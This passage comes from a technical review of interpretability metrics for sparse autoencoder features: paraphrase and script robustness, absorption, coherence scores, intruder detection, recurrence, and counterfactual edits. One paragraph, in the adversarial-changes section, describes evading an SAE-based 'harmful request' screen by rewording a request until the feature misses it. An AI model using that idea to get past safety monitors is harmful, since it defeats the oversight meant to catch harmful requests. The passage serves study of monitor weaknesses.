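| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The last two columns are the strongest evidence because the language, wording and meaning are identical and only the script differs. At layer 53, the features miss 34.6 percent of the Cyrillic versions and 25.6 percent of the Latin ones, a ratio of 1.35 (95 percent interval 1.23 to 1.48). There is no clear difference at layer 16. The gap at later layers also appears with labels from a second language model, in every topic category, and in the 1 and 12 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3.

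The comparison with English needs more caution. Karne chose features that were active on the English original, which makes them more likely to be active on an English paraphrase too. They are also more likely to be active on the Russian original, because Karne used the Russian paraphrase as the other selection text. Karne points out that the gap between 7.3 and 34.6 percent is therefore an upper bound on the true difference. A fairer design would choose features using one set of English sentences and measure their miss rate on others.

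As a null baseline, Karne used unrelated sentences of similar length in the same language and alphabet. At layer 53, the features were inactive on 94.5 percent of the unrelated English sentences and 96.3 percent of the unrelated Cyrillic ones, so they respond to something specific in the matching sentences. But at layer 16, the features were active on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, so some of the apparent reliability there may come from features that are active on a lot of text.

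Subtracting the two rates can lead to a different conclusion than dividing them. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests SAE features on paraphrases that its authors reviewed by hand, and uses paraphrases of other texts as the null baseline. It subtracts the baseline activation rate from the rate on the matching paraphrases to get the "retention gap". For Karne's features at layer 53, the gap is 92.7 − 5.5 = 87 points for English and 65.4 − 3.7 = 62 points for Cyrillic. Dividing the rates, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' score for images, gives about 17 for English and 18 for Cyrillic. The drop for Cyrillic doesn't show up in the ratio because the features are less active on all Cyrillic text, related or not. Reporting both rates is safest.

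Karne suggests that the misses reflect the makeup of the training data. English makes up 40 to 45 percent of the pages in a large web archive, Russian 6 to 7 percent and Serbian less than 0.3 percent, with Latin script outnumbering Cyrillic by an estimated 70 to 30. The miss rates have the same order, but four versions of a text can't establish a cause. The Cyrillic versions also take about 15 percent more tokens, but Karne found that this difference explains only about 3 percent of the variation in overlap between the full sets of active features. The extra tokens are therefore unlikely to cause the changes in those sets, though they may still affect the particular features that miss.

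### Why whole sets can agree while single features fail

Another study of the same two alphabets sounds much more encouraging. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared all the features that are active on one version of a sentence with all those active on the other. If A and B are the two sets, their Jaccard overlap is

J = (features in both A and B) / (features in A or B or both).

The study used 30 sentences and five Gemma models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The same sentence in the two alphabets had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets. Rewording a sentence without changing its alphabet gave 0.54, so changing the alphabet altered the sets slightly less than rewording did. From the smallest model to the largest, overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for matching sentences and fell from about 0.42 to 0.21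 for unrelated ones.

The study of 300 sentences found the same pattern in its own sets. In Gemma 3 27B, the average overlap between the two Serbian alphabets was 0.73. Even an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase overlapped by 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. But at layer 53 of that model, the features selected because they followed meaning missed about a third of the Cyrillic sentences.

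J counts every active feature equally, so features that are active on many kinds of text can keep it high even when the topic features fail. Suppose ten features are active on the Latin version of each sentence. Nine respond to common properties, such as the end of a sentence or the style of a news report, and one responds to the topic. On the Cyrillic version, the nine are still active, but the topic feature is inactive and some other feature is active instead. The two sets share nine features out of eleven, so J is 0.82. If this happens with every sentence, J remains 0.82 although the topic features have a miss rate of 100 percent.

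The set of active features can also change while the strongest individual features stay on. For one test in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in a short text with an ordinary synonym and compared the most active features before and after. Depending on the model and SAE, 66 to 73 percent of the set stayed the same, but none of the individual features chosen for the test switched on or off. The features tested for switching off had the highest activations on the original text, so the turnover must have been among weaker ones. A researcher who relies on one strong feature therefore can't infer much from a 30 percent change in the set and has to test that feature directly.

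Overlap between languages also depends heavily on the model. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five models solve school mathematics problems in six languages and, for each model, kept only the problems it solved in all six. They trained an SAE for each tested layer, with 128 features active at a time, and counted how many of the 128 were active in both languages when the same problem was given in two.

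| Model | Active features shared between two languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 11–15% in the earliest tested layers, rising to 50–62% |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% |

Two random sets of 128 from the 10,240 features of a Gemma SAE would share just over 1 percent, so 87 percent is far above chance. Some of the overlap could come from features that are active during any worked solution. The differences between models are a good reason not to generalise from Gemma. Karne repeated the set comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, where the overlap between alphabets was lower, at 0.48, but still the highest of the four comparisons. The miss rates of individual features were measured only in Gemma models.

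Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether shared features have the same function in each language. They copied the values of the shared features from a run in one language into a run in another, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed. They then trained a second kind of SAE to produce similar features for the same problem in every language, which raised the geometric similarity between languages at nearly every layer of every model. But this did not make the features interchangeable in Gemma, where the swaps became more disruptive per shared feature at all 16 layers tested.

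### What a miss means

The obvious reading of a miss is that the unit is narrow, but several other things can produce the same result.

Sometimes the concept in a feature's label isn't in the text. Karne inspected 60 of the missed pairs by hand and found that 92 percent of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but that the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58 percent of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English, Russian and Latin Serbian versions of a sentence about negotiations over prisoners' demands, and inactive on the Cyrillic one. This feature responds differently to the two alphabets, but it is hard to say that it missed emergency preparedness when the sentence is about something else. Karne did this check alone and could see which alphabet each feature had missed, so the 58 percent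 is rough. Still, a good part of the Serbian miss rate concerns features whose meaning nobody has correctly identified.

The result also depends on which token is measured. Karne recorded features only at the last token, so a feature that is active on the Serbian word for "skier" but inactive by the end of the sentence counts as a miss. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole sentence is not an easy fix, because when Karne tried this for the set comparison, nearly all the overlaps were close to 1. For a single feature, plotting its activation along the sentence would show whether it was ever active.

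Another feature may also be active in its place, as in feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One feature is active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" is active instead. The "short" feature is about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main S feature, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

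To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" feature to zero while the model was naming the first letter. This affected the correct answer far more than zeroing any other feature did. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature before zeroing it, the effect was no longer significant. The model was therefore using the first-letter information even though the feature that seemed to track it was inactive.

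Absorption follows from the way SAEs are trained. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Reconstructing p + s with separate features takes two activations of 1, so the total activation, which training penalizes, is 2. A single feature that points along p + s gives an equally good reconstruction with one activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

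Counting absorption in a real model requires independent evidence that the model encodes the concept. Chanin and colleagues use a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's whole list of activations. A token counts as absorbed if the probe identifies its first letter, the main features for that letter are all inactive, and one other feature, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect when set to zero. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

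They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. This is consistent with sensitivity falling as width increases, though Tian and colleagues did not measure how much of that fall comes from absorption. The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several features or the main feature stays weakly active. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, reports that such partial absorption is common. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the letter information to another token by that point.

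Zhang and colleagues found that the absorbing feature's concept usually overlaps only partly with the general one, rather than being a special case of it, as "short" is of words that begin with S. Where the two concepts overlap, the SAE uses the more specific one. In one SAE, the S feature is inactive on "stasis", and a feature for the letter sequence "st" is active instead. But the "st" feature is also active on "isStatic", which doesn't begin with S. Across the absorbing features they examined, about half of the activating tokens did not begin with the letter in question.

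The share of misses caused by absorption depends on the SAE. Zhang and colleagues attribute 19 percent of misses to absorption overall, but 50 to 71 percent in certain wide, sparse SAEs. Some of the other misses come from the model rather than the SAE. For example, the probe correctly classified 84 tokens from Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the B feature missed, and only one of these misses was due to absorption. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the first letter of these words weakly. A successful probe therefore shows that the model encodes some information, but the signal may be too faint to activate any feature.

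In an SAE that keeps only the K strongest features on each token, a researcher can also look at a feature's score before this selection. Zhang and colleagues did so for tokens on which a general letter feature was inactive and a narrower one was active. With K set to 20, the general feature's score was positive on 85 to 96 percent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random feature. On most of these tokens, then, the general feature responded to the letter but was dropped because other features scored higher. With K at 80 or above, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so keeping a few more features would rarely have made it active.

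The Serbian misses have not been sorted in this way. Karne did not examine which features were active instead, and notes that a more general feature may take over when the text is in a less familiar form. A probe for the concept would help distinguish that case from one where the model never understood the Cyrillic sentence. The probe would need training on several languages and both alphabets, because one trained only on English could fail on Cyrillic for the same reason as the feature.

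### Changes chosen to defeat the feature

Paraphrases and translations test how a feature behaves under ordinary changes to the input. Someone who wants to keep a feature from activating can search for the change that suppresses it most. Li and colleagues report, in the version of their paper published in 2026, that tiny adversarial changes to the input can alter SAE features in most of the settings they tested, with little effect on the model's own activations.

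Li and colleagues used probes to check whether the model still represented four concepts after the changes to the input, including whether a request is harmful and whether a text is positive in tone. The probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in most cases less than 2.5 points. So the concept was usually still detectable, and the change was in the features. Each change to the input involved a single token, which Li and colleagues assume alters the meaning only slightly. This assumption is less certain than it would be for a synonym, and some of the changed features may have been responding correctly to the new token.

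For most claims about what a unit tracks, the ordinary changes matter more, and the strongest features did well on them, since replacing a word with a synonym never switched one off. The adversarial result matters when somebody has a reason to avoid detection, for example when a company uses a "harmful request" feature to screen what people type. Even if the feature rarely misses a paraphrase, people who want to get past the screen can keep rewording a request until the feature misses it.

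## Checking whether the activating inputs resemble one another

A unit that responds to both tigers and cars can pass every rotation test if it keeps responding when either picture is rotated. A researcher can detect such a mixture by comparing the activating inputs with one another. If the unit tracks one concept, these inputs should resemble each other more than random inputs do. A coherence score measures this resemblance, usually with an encoder, a separate network that turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding and gives similar inputs similar embeddings.

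### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues built such a score for image models in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). "Monosemantic" means having one meaning. Computing the score for one unit takes four steps.

1. Run the encoder on a large, varied set of pictures. For every two pictures n and m, compute the similarity s_nm, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
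2. Record the unit's activation on each picture, and rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result a_n.
3. Give each pair the weight w_nm = a_n · a_m, so that a pair counts only if both pictures activate the unit.
4. Take the weighted average over all pairs of different pictures:

MS = Σ w_nm · s_nm / Σ w_nm.

Weighting the pairs removes the need to choose how many of the most strongly activating pictures to compare. The paper's text describes a weighted average, but its printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. Only a weighted average fits the published scores. Under the printed formula, a unit active on 1 percent of the pictures could score at most about 0.0001.

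Suppose four pictures activate a unit equally and the others do not activate it at all. The four pictures form six pairs, each with weight 1. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.8. If instead two pictures show tigers and two show cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each kind and 0.2 across kinds, then two pairs are within a kind and four are across. The score is (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.4, half what it was when all the pictures were similar.

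If the four pictures all show dogs on lawns, every pair may again have a similarity of 0.8, so the score would be 0.8 whether the unit responds to the dogs or to the grass. A coherence score can therefore detect a unit that responds to a mixture of concepts, but not one that responds to a correlated feature instead of the intended concept.

Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, using another image model, DINOv2, as the encoder. In each of the five layers they tested, the best neuron scored only 0.01. In SAEs with as many features as the layer had neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the SAE design. In SAEs 64 times as wide, the best feature scored 1.00.

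The best score overstates how well an SAE's features score in general, especially for a wider SAE, which has more features to choose from. A score of 1.00 also requires the encoder to represent all the pictures with any real weight almost identically, which is most likely when a feature is active on only two or three pictures. The averages are much lower. For CLIP's last layer, the better of the two SAE designs averaged 0.16 at the layer's own width, 0.23 at four times that width and 0.13 at 64 times. Sparsity had a larger effect. SAEs limited to one feature per picture averaged 0.37, compared with 0.07 for those allowed 50, but they captured 31 percent of the variance in the model's activations instead of 75 percent.

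The best and the worst raw neuron both scored 0.01, which would be unlikely if the score reflected what each neuron responds to. More likely, a raw neuron has some activation on nearly every picture. After rescaling, nearly every pair of pictures then has some weight, and the score comes out close to the average similarity of the whole collection. A neuron whose twenty strongest pictures all show parrots would probably score about 0.01 too. The low scores are therefore good evidence that raw neurons are not sparse, but weaker evidence that their strongest activations mix concepts.

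To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 strongest pictures for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs of units. The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 79 percent of pairs. Agreement was 56 percent when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 93 percent when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is thus a fair stand-in for human judgement of the pictures. But the question was about resemblance, so the answers cannot show that the unit responds to whatever the pictures have in common.

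### How the encoder changes the score

Pach and colleagues repeated the measurement with a smaller CLIP model as the encoder, and the scores changed a lot. The first two rows below show the average scores for CLIP's last layer, with an SAE four times as wide as that layer.

| | DINOv2 as encoder | CLIP as encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| SAE features | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| SAE features, rescaled | 0.22 | 0.27 |

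Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, attribute the difference to the shape of the embedding space. Some encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated pictures have similar embeddings. On a collection of everyday photographs, the average similarity between two pictures was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for the captioning model BLIP2, and 0.52 for CLIP. The MonoSemanticity scores they computed with these encoders followed the same order.

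A score of 0.5 is therefore far above chance with DINOv2 and close to chance with CLIP. The average similarity b of randomly chosen pictures is the natural null baseline, and a simple correction is

(MS − b) / (1 − b),

which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical pictures. The last row of the table applies it, with the raw neurons' average as an estimate of b, and the two encoders then nearly agree. The correction is rough, because similarities need not be spread evenly between b and 1, but an uncorrected score is hard to interpret at all.

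Changing the encoder affects how high the scores are more than how they rank the units. In the study with human judges, DINOv2 and CLIP scores agreed with people about equally often. It is therefore safer to rank units using scores from one encoder than to compare scores from different encoders.

Rescaling doesn't help if the encoder misses a difference that matters. An encoder that gives tigers and tabby cats nearly the same embedding will make a mixture of the two look like one concept. Using the model under test as its own encoder is especially risky, because any concepts the model fails to separate will also look alike in the measurement.

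Filus and Pokuciński compare pictures without a separate encoder. They describe each picture by the set of SAE features active on it, and score a unit by the average Jaccard overlap between the sets for two of its activating pictures. They reason that a feature for birds' wings will usually occur together with features for beaks and feathers, while the pictures that activate a polysemantic feature have less in common. One example feature responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Its MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3, higher than that of a less mixed feature, but its overlap score was only 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the less mixed one. Across features, the correlation between the two scores was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 in SAEs trained on CLIP.

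A weakness of the overlap score is that it increases with anything the pictures share. Photos of dogs on lawns all activate the same features for fur, ears and grass, so the dogs would raise a grass unit's score. The score also depends on the other features in the SAE, so it could change if the SAE were retrained, even if the unit stayed the same.

### Comparing only the regions that drive the unit

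An embedding of the whole picture includes much that has nothing to do with the unit. For example, a unit that responds to helmets may be active on a cyclist in a street and a football player on a field. The similarity score is low because the scenes differ, even though the unit has one clear meaning.

The C²-score, from *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), compares only the part of each picture that activates the unit. FaCT is an image classifier with a built-in SAE. For a given picture, its layers act as an exact weighted sum of the pixels, so the pixels' contributions add up to the unit's activation. The score uses these contributions to locate the part of the picture that activates the unit.

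1. For each picture I, compute every pixel's contribution to the unit's activation, and scale the contributions so that they sum to 1.
2. Use DINOv2 and a second network that sharpens its output to get an embedding for every pixel. Subtract the average embedding of the whole dataset.
3. Average the pixel embeddings, weighted by the contributions. The result, e_I, describes what the unit responded to in that picture.
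4. Let S_I be picture I's share of the unit's total activation, and add up over all pairs of different pictures:

consistency = Σ S_I · S_J · cos(e_I, e_J).

5. Subtract the consistency of a "random concept", which has a random contribution map on every picture.

The random concept is a null baseline, and its consistency depends strongly on which pictures are used. Its consistency was 0.0005 over all of ImageNet's categories, but averaged 0.40 within a single category because photographs of the same kind of object resemble one another. A method that searches for concepts within one category at a time could therefore reach 0.40 without finding a concept. Anyone testing a single unit has the same problem if its activating examples all come from one narrow source.

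In the last block of a standard image network, the features in *FaCT* had an average C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's own channels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable various units were. The ranking by C²-score correlated positively with every volunteer's ranking, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7. The researchers designed the study to compare types of unit rather than to test the score, so the result is encouraging but indirect support for the score.

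A grass unit would still get a high C²-score, but its contribution maps would highlight the lawn, so a person who expected a dog unit could see the mistake after looking at a few maps. This works only if the maps are exact. *FaCT* produces exact maps by design, but most other networks need an approximate method, which may mark the wrong region.

### Finding the intruder in text

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested two ways of measuring the coherence of features in language models. In intruder detection, a judge sees five short passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates a different feature instead. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Marks show which of their tokens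 activated the feature, and the intruder has about as many marks, placed on random tokens.

Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 56 features from SAEs on SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent when the passages came from the top of the activation range. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Each feature had only about 10 to 20 trials, so its score has a standard error of roughly 12 percentage points.

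The same task can show whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. In this version, all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder does so at a different strength. If a feature were an on-off detector for one concept, strong and weak examples would look alike, and the judge would have to guess, with a 20 percent chance of being right. With four passages from the top tenth of activation strengths and one from the bottom tenth, the judge, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, picked the intruder 51 percent of the time. Many features therefore change their meaning as their activation weakens, much as the Golden Gate Bridge feature extends to other landmarks.

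Example embedding scoring is the second method, and it replaces the judge with a small encoder for text. Take a new passage q and compute

Δ(q) = average similarity of q to activating passages − average similarity of q to non-activating passages.

If the activating passages lie close together, Δ should be higher when q also activates the feature. The final score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing. This method needs very little computation. Paulo and Belrose measured how strongly four scores correlated with the human intruder scores on the 56 features, and this method's score correlated much less strongly than the intruder detection score did.

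| Score | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding scoring | 0.48 |

The first row has an advantage because the model and the people did the same task, whereas fuzzing and detection also depend on the quality of a written description. With 56 features, a correlation of 0.48 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.25 to 0.66, which is too wide to distinguish the last two rows.

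Paulo and Belrose attribute the poor result to the encoder summarising the whole passage, when the feature may respond to a single token. A feature for the word "but" is active in recipes, court rulings and match reports, whose embeddings have little in common. A person can solve the task easily because the activating word is marked. The encoder's input includes the same marks, but they are unfamiliar punctuation that it probably has not learned to interpret. The encoder is also small, with only 22 million parameters. Weighting each token's embedding by the feature's activation, as the C²-score does with pixels, would address the main problem.

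Language models can fail at the task for trivial reasons. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) ran intruder detection on a model that predicts protein shapes, using stretches of amino acids instead of passages. They included 20 features known to respond to one amino acid. When their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could write only 16 tokens, it scored 17 percent on these features, which is no better than guessing. With 512 tokens, it scored 97 percent. Without this positive control, the low score would have looked like proof that the features were meaningless.

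### What the judge responds to

A correct answer shows that the four examples share something the intruder lacks, but that may be something simpler than the concept in question. Jedryszek and Crook compared the judge with a rule that looks only at which amino acids carry marks. Over 5,640 trials on 141 features, the rule found the intruder 36.3 percent of the time and the judge 34.3 percent. The judge was right at least half the time on 17 features, and the rule was too on 16 of them. In the 150 trials where the intruder's marks fell mostly on the same amino acid as the others', the judge's accuracy dropped to 15 percent. Their prompt told the judge to look first at which amino acids were marked, which probably made the drop larger.

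A feature can legitimately track shared amino acid letters. But if a feature is claimed to detect zinc-binding sites in proteins, the intruder should have the same amino acids at a site that doesn't bind zinc. Similarly, the intruder for a supposed sarcasm feature should be a sincere passage on the same subject and in the same style. Otherwise, the judge can identify the intruder by its subject.

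The marks can also reveal the intruder, as they did in fuzzing. Jedryszek and Crook copied the intruder's marks from another activating example of the same feature, and a rule that used only the positions of the marks found the intruder 20 percent of the time. If they had placed the marks at random, the rule would have found it 80 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose did place theirs at random, so their judges' accuracy may come partly from the marks.

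### Human intuition as the standard

Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard, and accept a language model as a judge only to the extent that it agrees with people. They call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp what its activating examples have in common and so tell them from non-activating ones, even if the person cannot put the meaning into words. This seems right for many features. For example, people can recognise a style of writing before they can describe it, and requiring a description would count a feature that tracks such a style as a failure.

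They also found that people mostly scored higher than the language models on the same features. This suggests that the models weren't succeeding through obscure patterns that no person would notice. But the human evidence is thin. The judges were the two authors, who know how SAE features tend to behave, and their agreement (a correlation of 0.87) was measured on only 40 features with three to five trials each.

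One objection to this standard is that a model may use concepts that people don't have. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that neurons which seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern that people have overlooked. Human judges would reject such a unit. Their judgement is the right standard for a claim that a unit tracks dogs, because that claim uses a human concept. But their failure to see a pattern isn't enough to show that a unit has no coherent function.

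### Broad concepts with dissimilar instances

Two bats and two whales would also score 0.4 if their similarities matched those of the two tigers and two cars. Yet a unit that responds to bats and whales may be correctly tracking mammals. The similarities alone are not enough to tell whether a unit responds to a mixture of two concepts or to one concept with two very different kinds of instance.

Pach and colleagues measured how MonoSemanticity scores vary with the breadth of a feature. They trained an SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with features arranged in five levels, from a few general ones to many specific ones. The average score rose from 0.06 at the most general level to 0.24 at the most specific, and the highest score rose from 0.11 to 0.76. Some general features may have been mixtures of concepts, but a correct feature for "animal" would also score low, because a beetle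 and a heron look nothing alike.

Coherence can therefore conflict with invariance. With most image encoders, the Halle Berry neuron, which also responded to her written name, would have a lower coherence score than a neuron that responded only to photographs of her face. But the second neuron is narrower and so a worse candidate for tracking the person. A researcher who searches a large SAE for the most coherent features will tend to find narrow ones.

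When a score is low, the distribution of the examples can help explain why. Two separate, tight groups suggest either two concepts or one concept with two forms, and a person has to decide which. An even spread suggests a broad concept or a unit with no clear meaning. Intruder detection works better than embeddings for broad concepts, because a judge shown a beetle, a heron, a trout, a bat and a teapot will pick the teapot as the only one that isn't an animal.

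### Whether a feature recurs across training runs

SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same activations can produce different features. Researchers sometimes consider a feature more real if it reappears. To check, they compare the feature's direction with every direction in the new SAE and count a match if the highest cosine similarity is at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter criterion, which requires the weights that activate the feature to match too.

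Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, differing only in their random start, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature in one SAE had a match in about 75 percent of the other 95. Many features recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 percent of unstable features and 11 percent of stable ones.

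The share of features that recur depends heavily on the training settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56 percent with 128, and almost none with 256. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the figure is often below half. One setting is weak grounds for concluding that nearly every feature of the SAE with 256 active features is meaningless, so a feature's recurrence is informative only in comparison with features trained the same way.

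A feature can also fail to recur even when the new SAE has captured the same information. Suppose one run produces three directions at right angles, and another produces a direction that mixes them equally. The mixed direction has a cosine of 1/√3, about 0.58, with each of the three, so it counts as unmatched, even though the three together reproduce it exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this on a large scale. The unstable features of different runs spanned largely the same region of activation space, but divided it differently in each run.

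Jedryszek and Crook tested whether recurrence predicts coherence. Of 17 features that recurred well in two other runs, 9 passed intruder detection, compared with 8 of the remaining 124. However, the share of a feature's activations that fall on its most frequent amino acid predicted coherence better, and measuring it requires only one SAE. Recurrence also missed some of the most interesting features. Four features that respond at zinc-binding sites fell below the cut-off, as did one that detects a three-amino-acid motif in enzymes called kinases. The kinase feature was active on 9 of the 23 copies of the motif in the data and nowhere else in the proteins that contain it. Shared regions do not seem to explain these misses, because the groups of features around these five overlapped less between runs than those around ordinary amino-acid features.

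Recurrence is good evidence that a feature reflects something in the activations rather than an accident of one training run, but it is weak evidence of what the feature reflects. All the runs use the same model and data, so if dogs and grass always occur together, the same spurious feature can appear every time. A feature can also recur without the model having learned anything. Jedryszek and Crook point out that SAEs find hundreds of amino-acid features even in a protein model with shuffled weights, and features this simple are the most likely to recur.

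## Editing the input so that only the concept changes

If every photograph that activates a unit shows a dog on a lawn, a researcher can test whether the unit responds to the dog or to the grass by editing the photographs, but not by rotating them or comparing them with one another. The researcher makes one copy with the dog erased and the lawn kept, and another with the dog kept and the lawn replaced by a carpet. A unit that tracks dogs should respond much less to the first copy and about as strongly as before to the second.

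### The two-sided test

Take n inputs that contain the concept. For each input x, make a version x⁻ that lacks the concept but is otherwise unchanged, and a version x′ that keeps the concept but changes something else. The two effects are mean paired differences in activation:

D_remove = (1/n) × the sum of [f(x) − f(x⁻)]

D_keep = (1/n) × the sum of [f(x) − f(x′)].

If the unit tracks the concept, D_remove is large and D_keep is close to zero. The table shows how five idealised units would respond if each had an activation of 8 on the original photograph.

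| The unit responds to | Dog erased | Lawn replaced | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Grass | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Either dogs or grass | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Dogs, but only on grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A unit that responds only to dogs on grass would pass a test that only erased dogs. Without an edit that erases both the dog and the grass, a polysemantic unit that responds to either one would look the same as a unit that is always active.

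Pairing each photograph with its edited copy makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose activations vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 4, and erasing the dog lowers them by an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs. With 25 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√25 = 0.2, so the effect is clear. Comparing 25 photographs of dogs with 25 unrelated photographs would give a standard error of about 1.1, and the same effect could easily be noise.

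D_keep can be zero even when the unit is not invariant, because changes in opposite directions cancel. This happens, for example, if half of the new backgrounds raise the activation by 3 and half lower it by 3. It is safer to report the average absolute change as well.

The test also needs control edits, because any editing tool leaves traces. If the tool erases a dog and paints in the gap, the control erases an irrelevant object of similar size, such as a bucket, and fills the gap in the same way. If erasing dogs lowers the activation by 6 and erasing buckets lowers it by 1, only about 5 of the 6 is due to the dogs.

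### Features for reasoning

The most thorough use of such edits on language models tested SAE features that supposedly track reasoning. Researchers usually find these features by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with ordinary text, and keeping the features whose activations differ most. But text of the first kind also contains many phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features respond to the reasoning or to the phrases.

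They required a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, not to be activated by phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and to stay active when the reasoning was paraphrased. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and text collection, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They measured separation by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's average activations on the two kinds of text divided by the pooled standard deviation.

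The first test adds the phrases without the reasoning. For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most, then inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting short sequences with their usual context. They then classified each feature by the method that had the strongest effect. The table pools the 14 combinations for which the main results give full counts.

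| Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of candidate features |
|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

In individual combinations, between 45 and 90 percent of the features showed at least a small effect. The large effects are strong evidence against the reasoning interpretation, because adding a few words to unrelated text was enough to produce them. The small effects are weaker evidence, because a feature might respond slightly to "therefore" and far more to an actual deduction, and because choosing the strongest of several methods makes small effects more likely to appear. Comparing the edited text with both untouched text and text given the same number of random tokens would show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

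The second test covered 248 of the features that the inserted tokens had hardly affected. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, proposed what each feature might detect, based on the examples that activated it most. It then wrote non-reasoning text that fit the proposal, and paraphrased the strongest reasoning examples while keeping their logic. The new text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds for each feature, and stopped early once it had three false positives and three misses.

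None of the 248 features passed the test, and the model classified 236 of them with high confidence as tracking something other than reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out", or to the formal style of "We are given".

Because the procedure searches for failures, this result shows that each feature can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary text. Even the features that missed only 7 percent of English paraphrases in Karne's test would produce three misses in about 40 attempts. A positive control would make it more informative that no feature survived. If a feature for something simple, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, also failed under the same search, the test would be too strict. Another limitation is that the same language model wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification.

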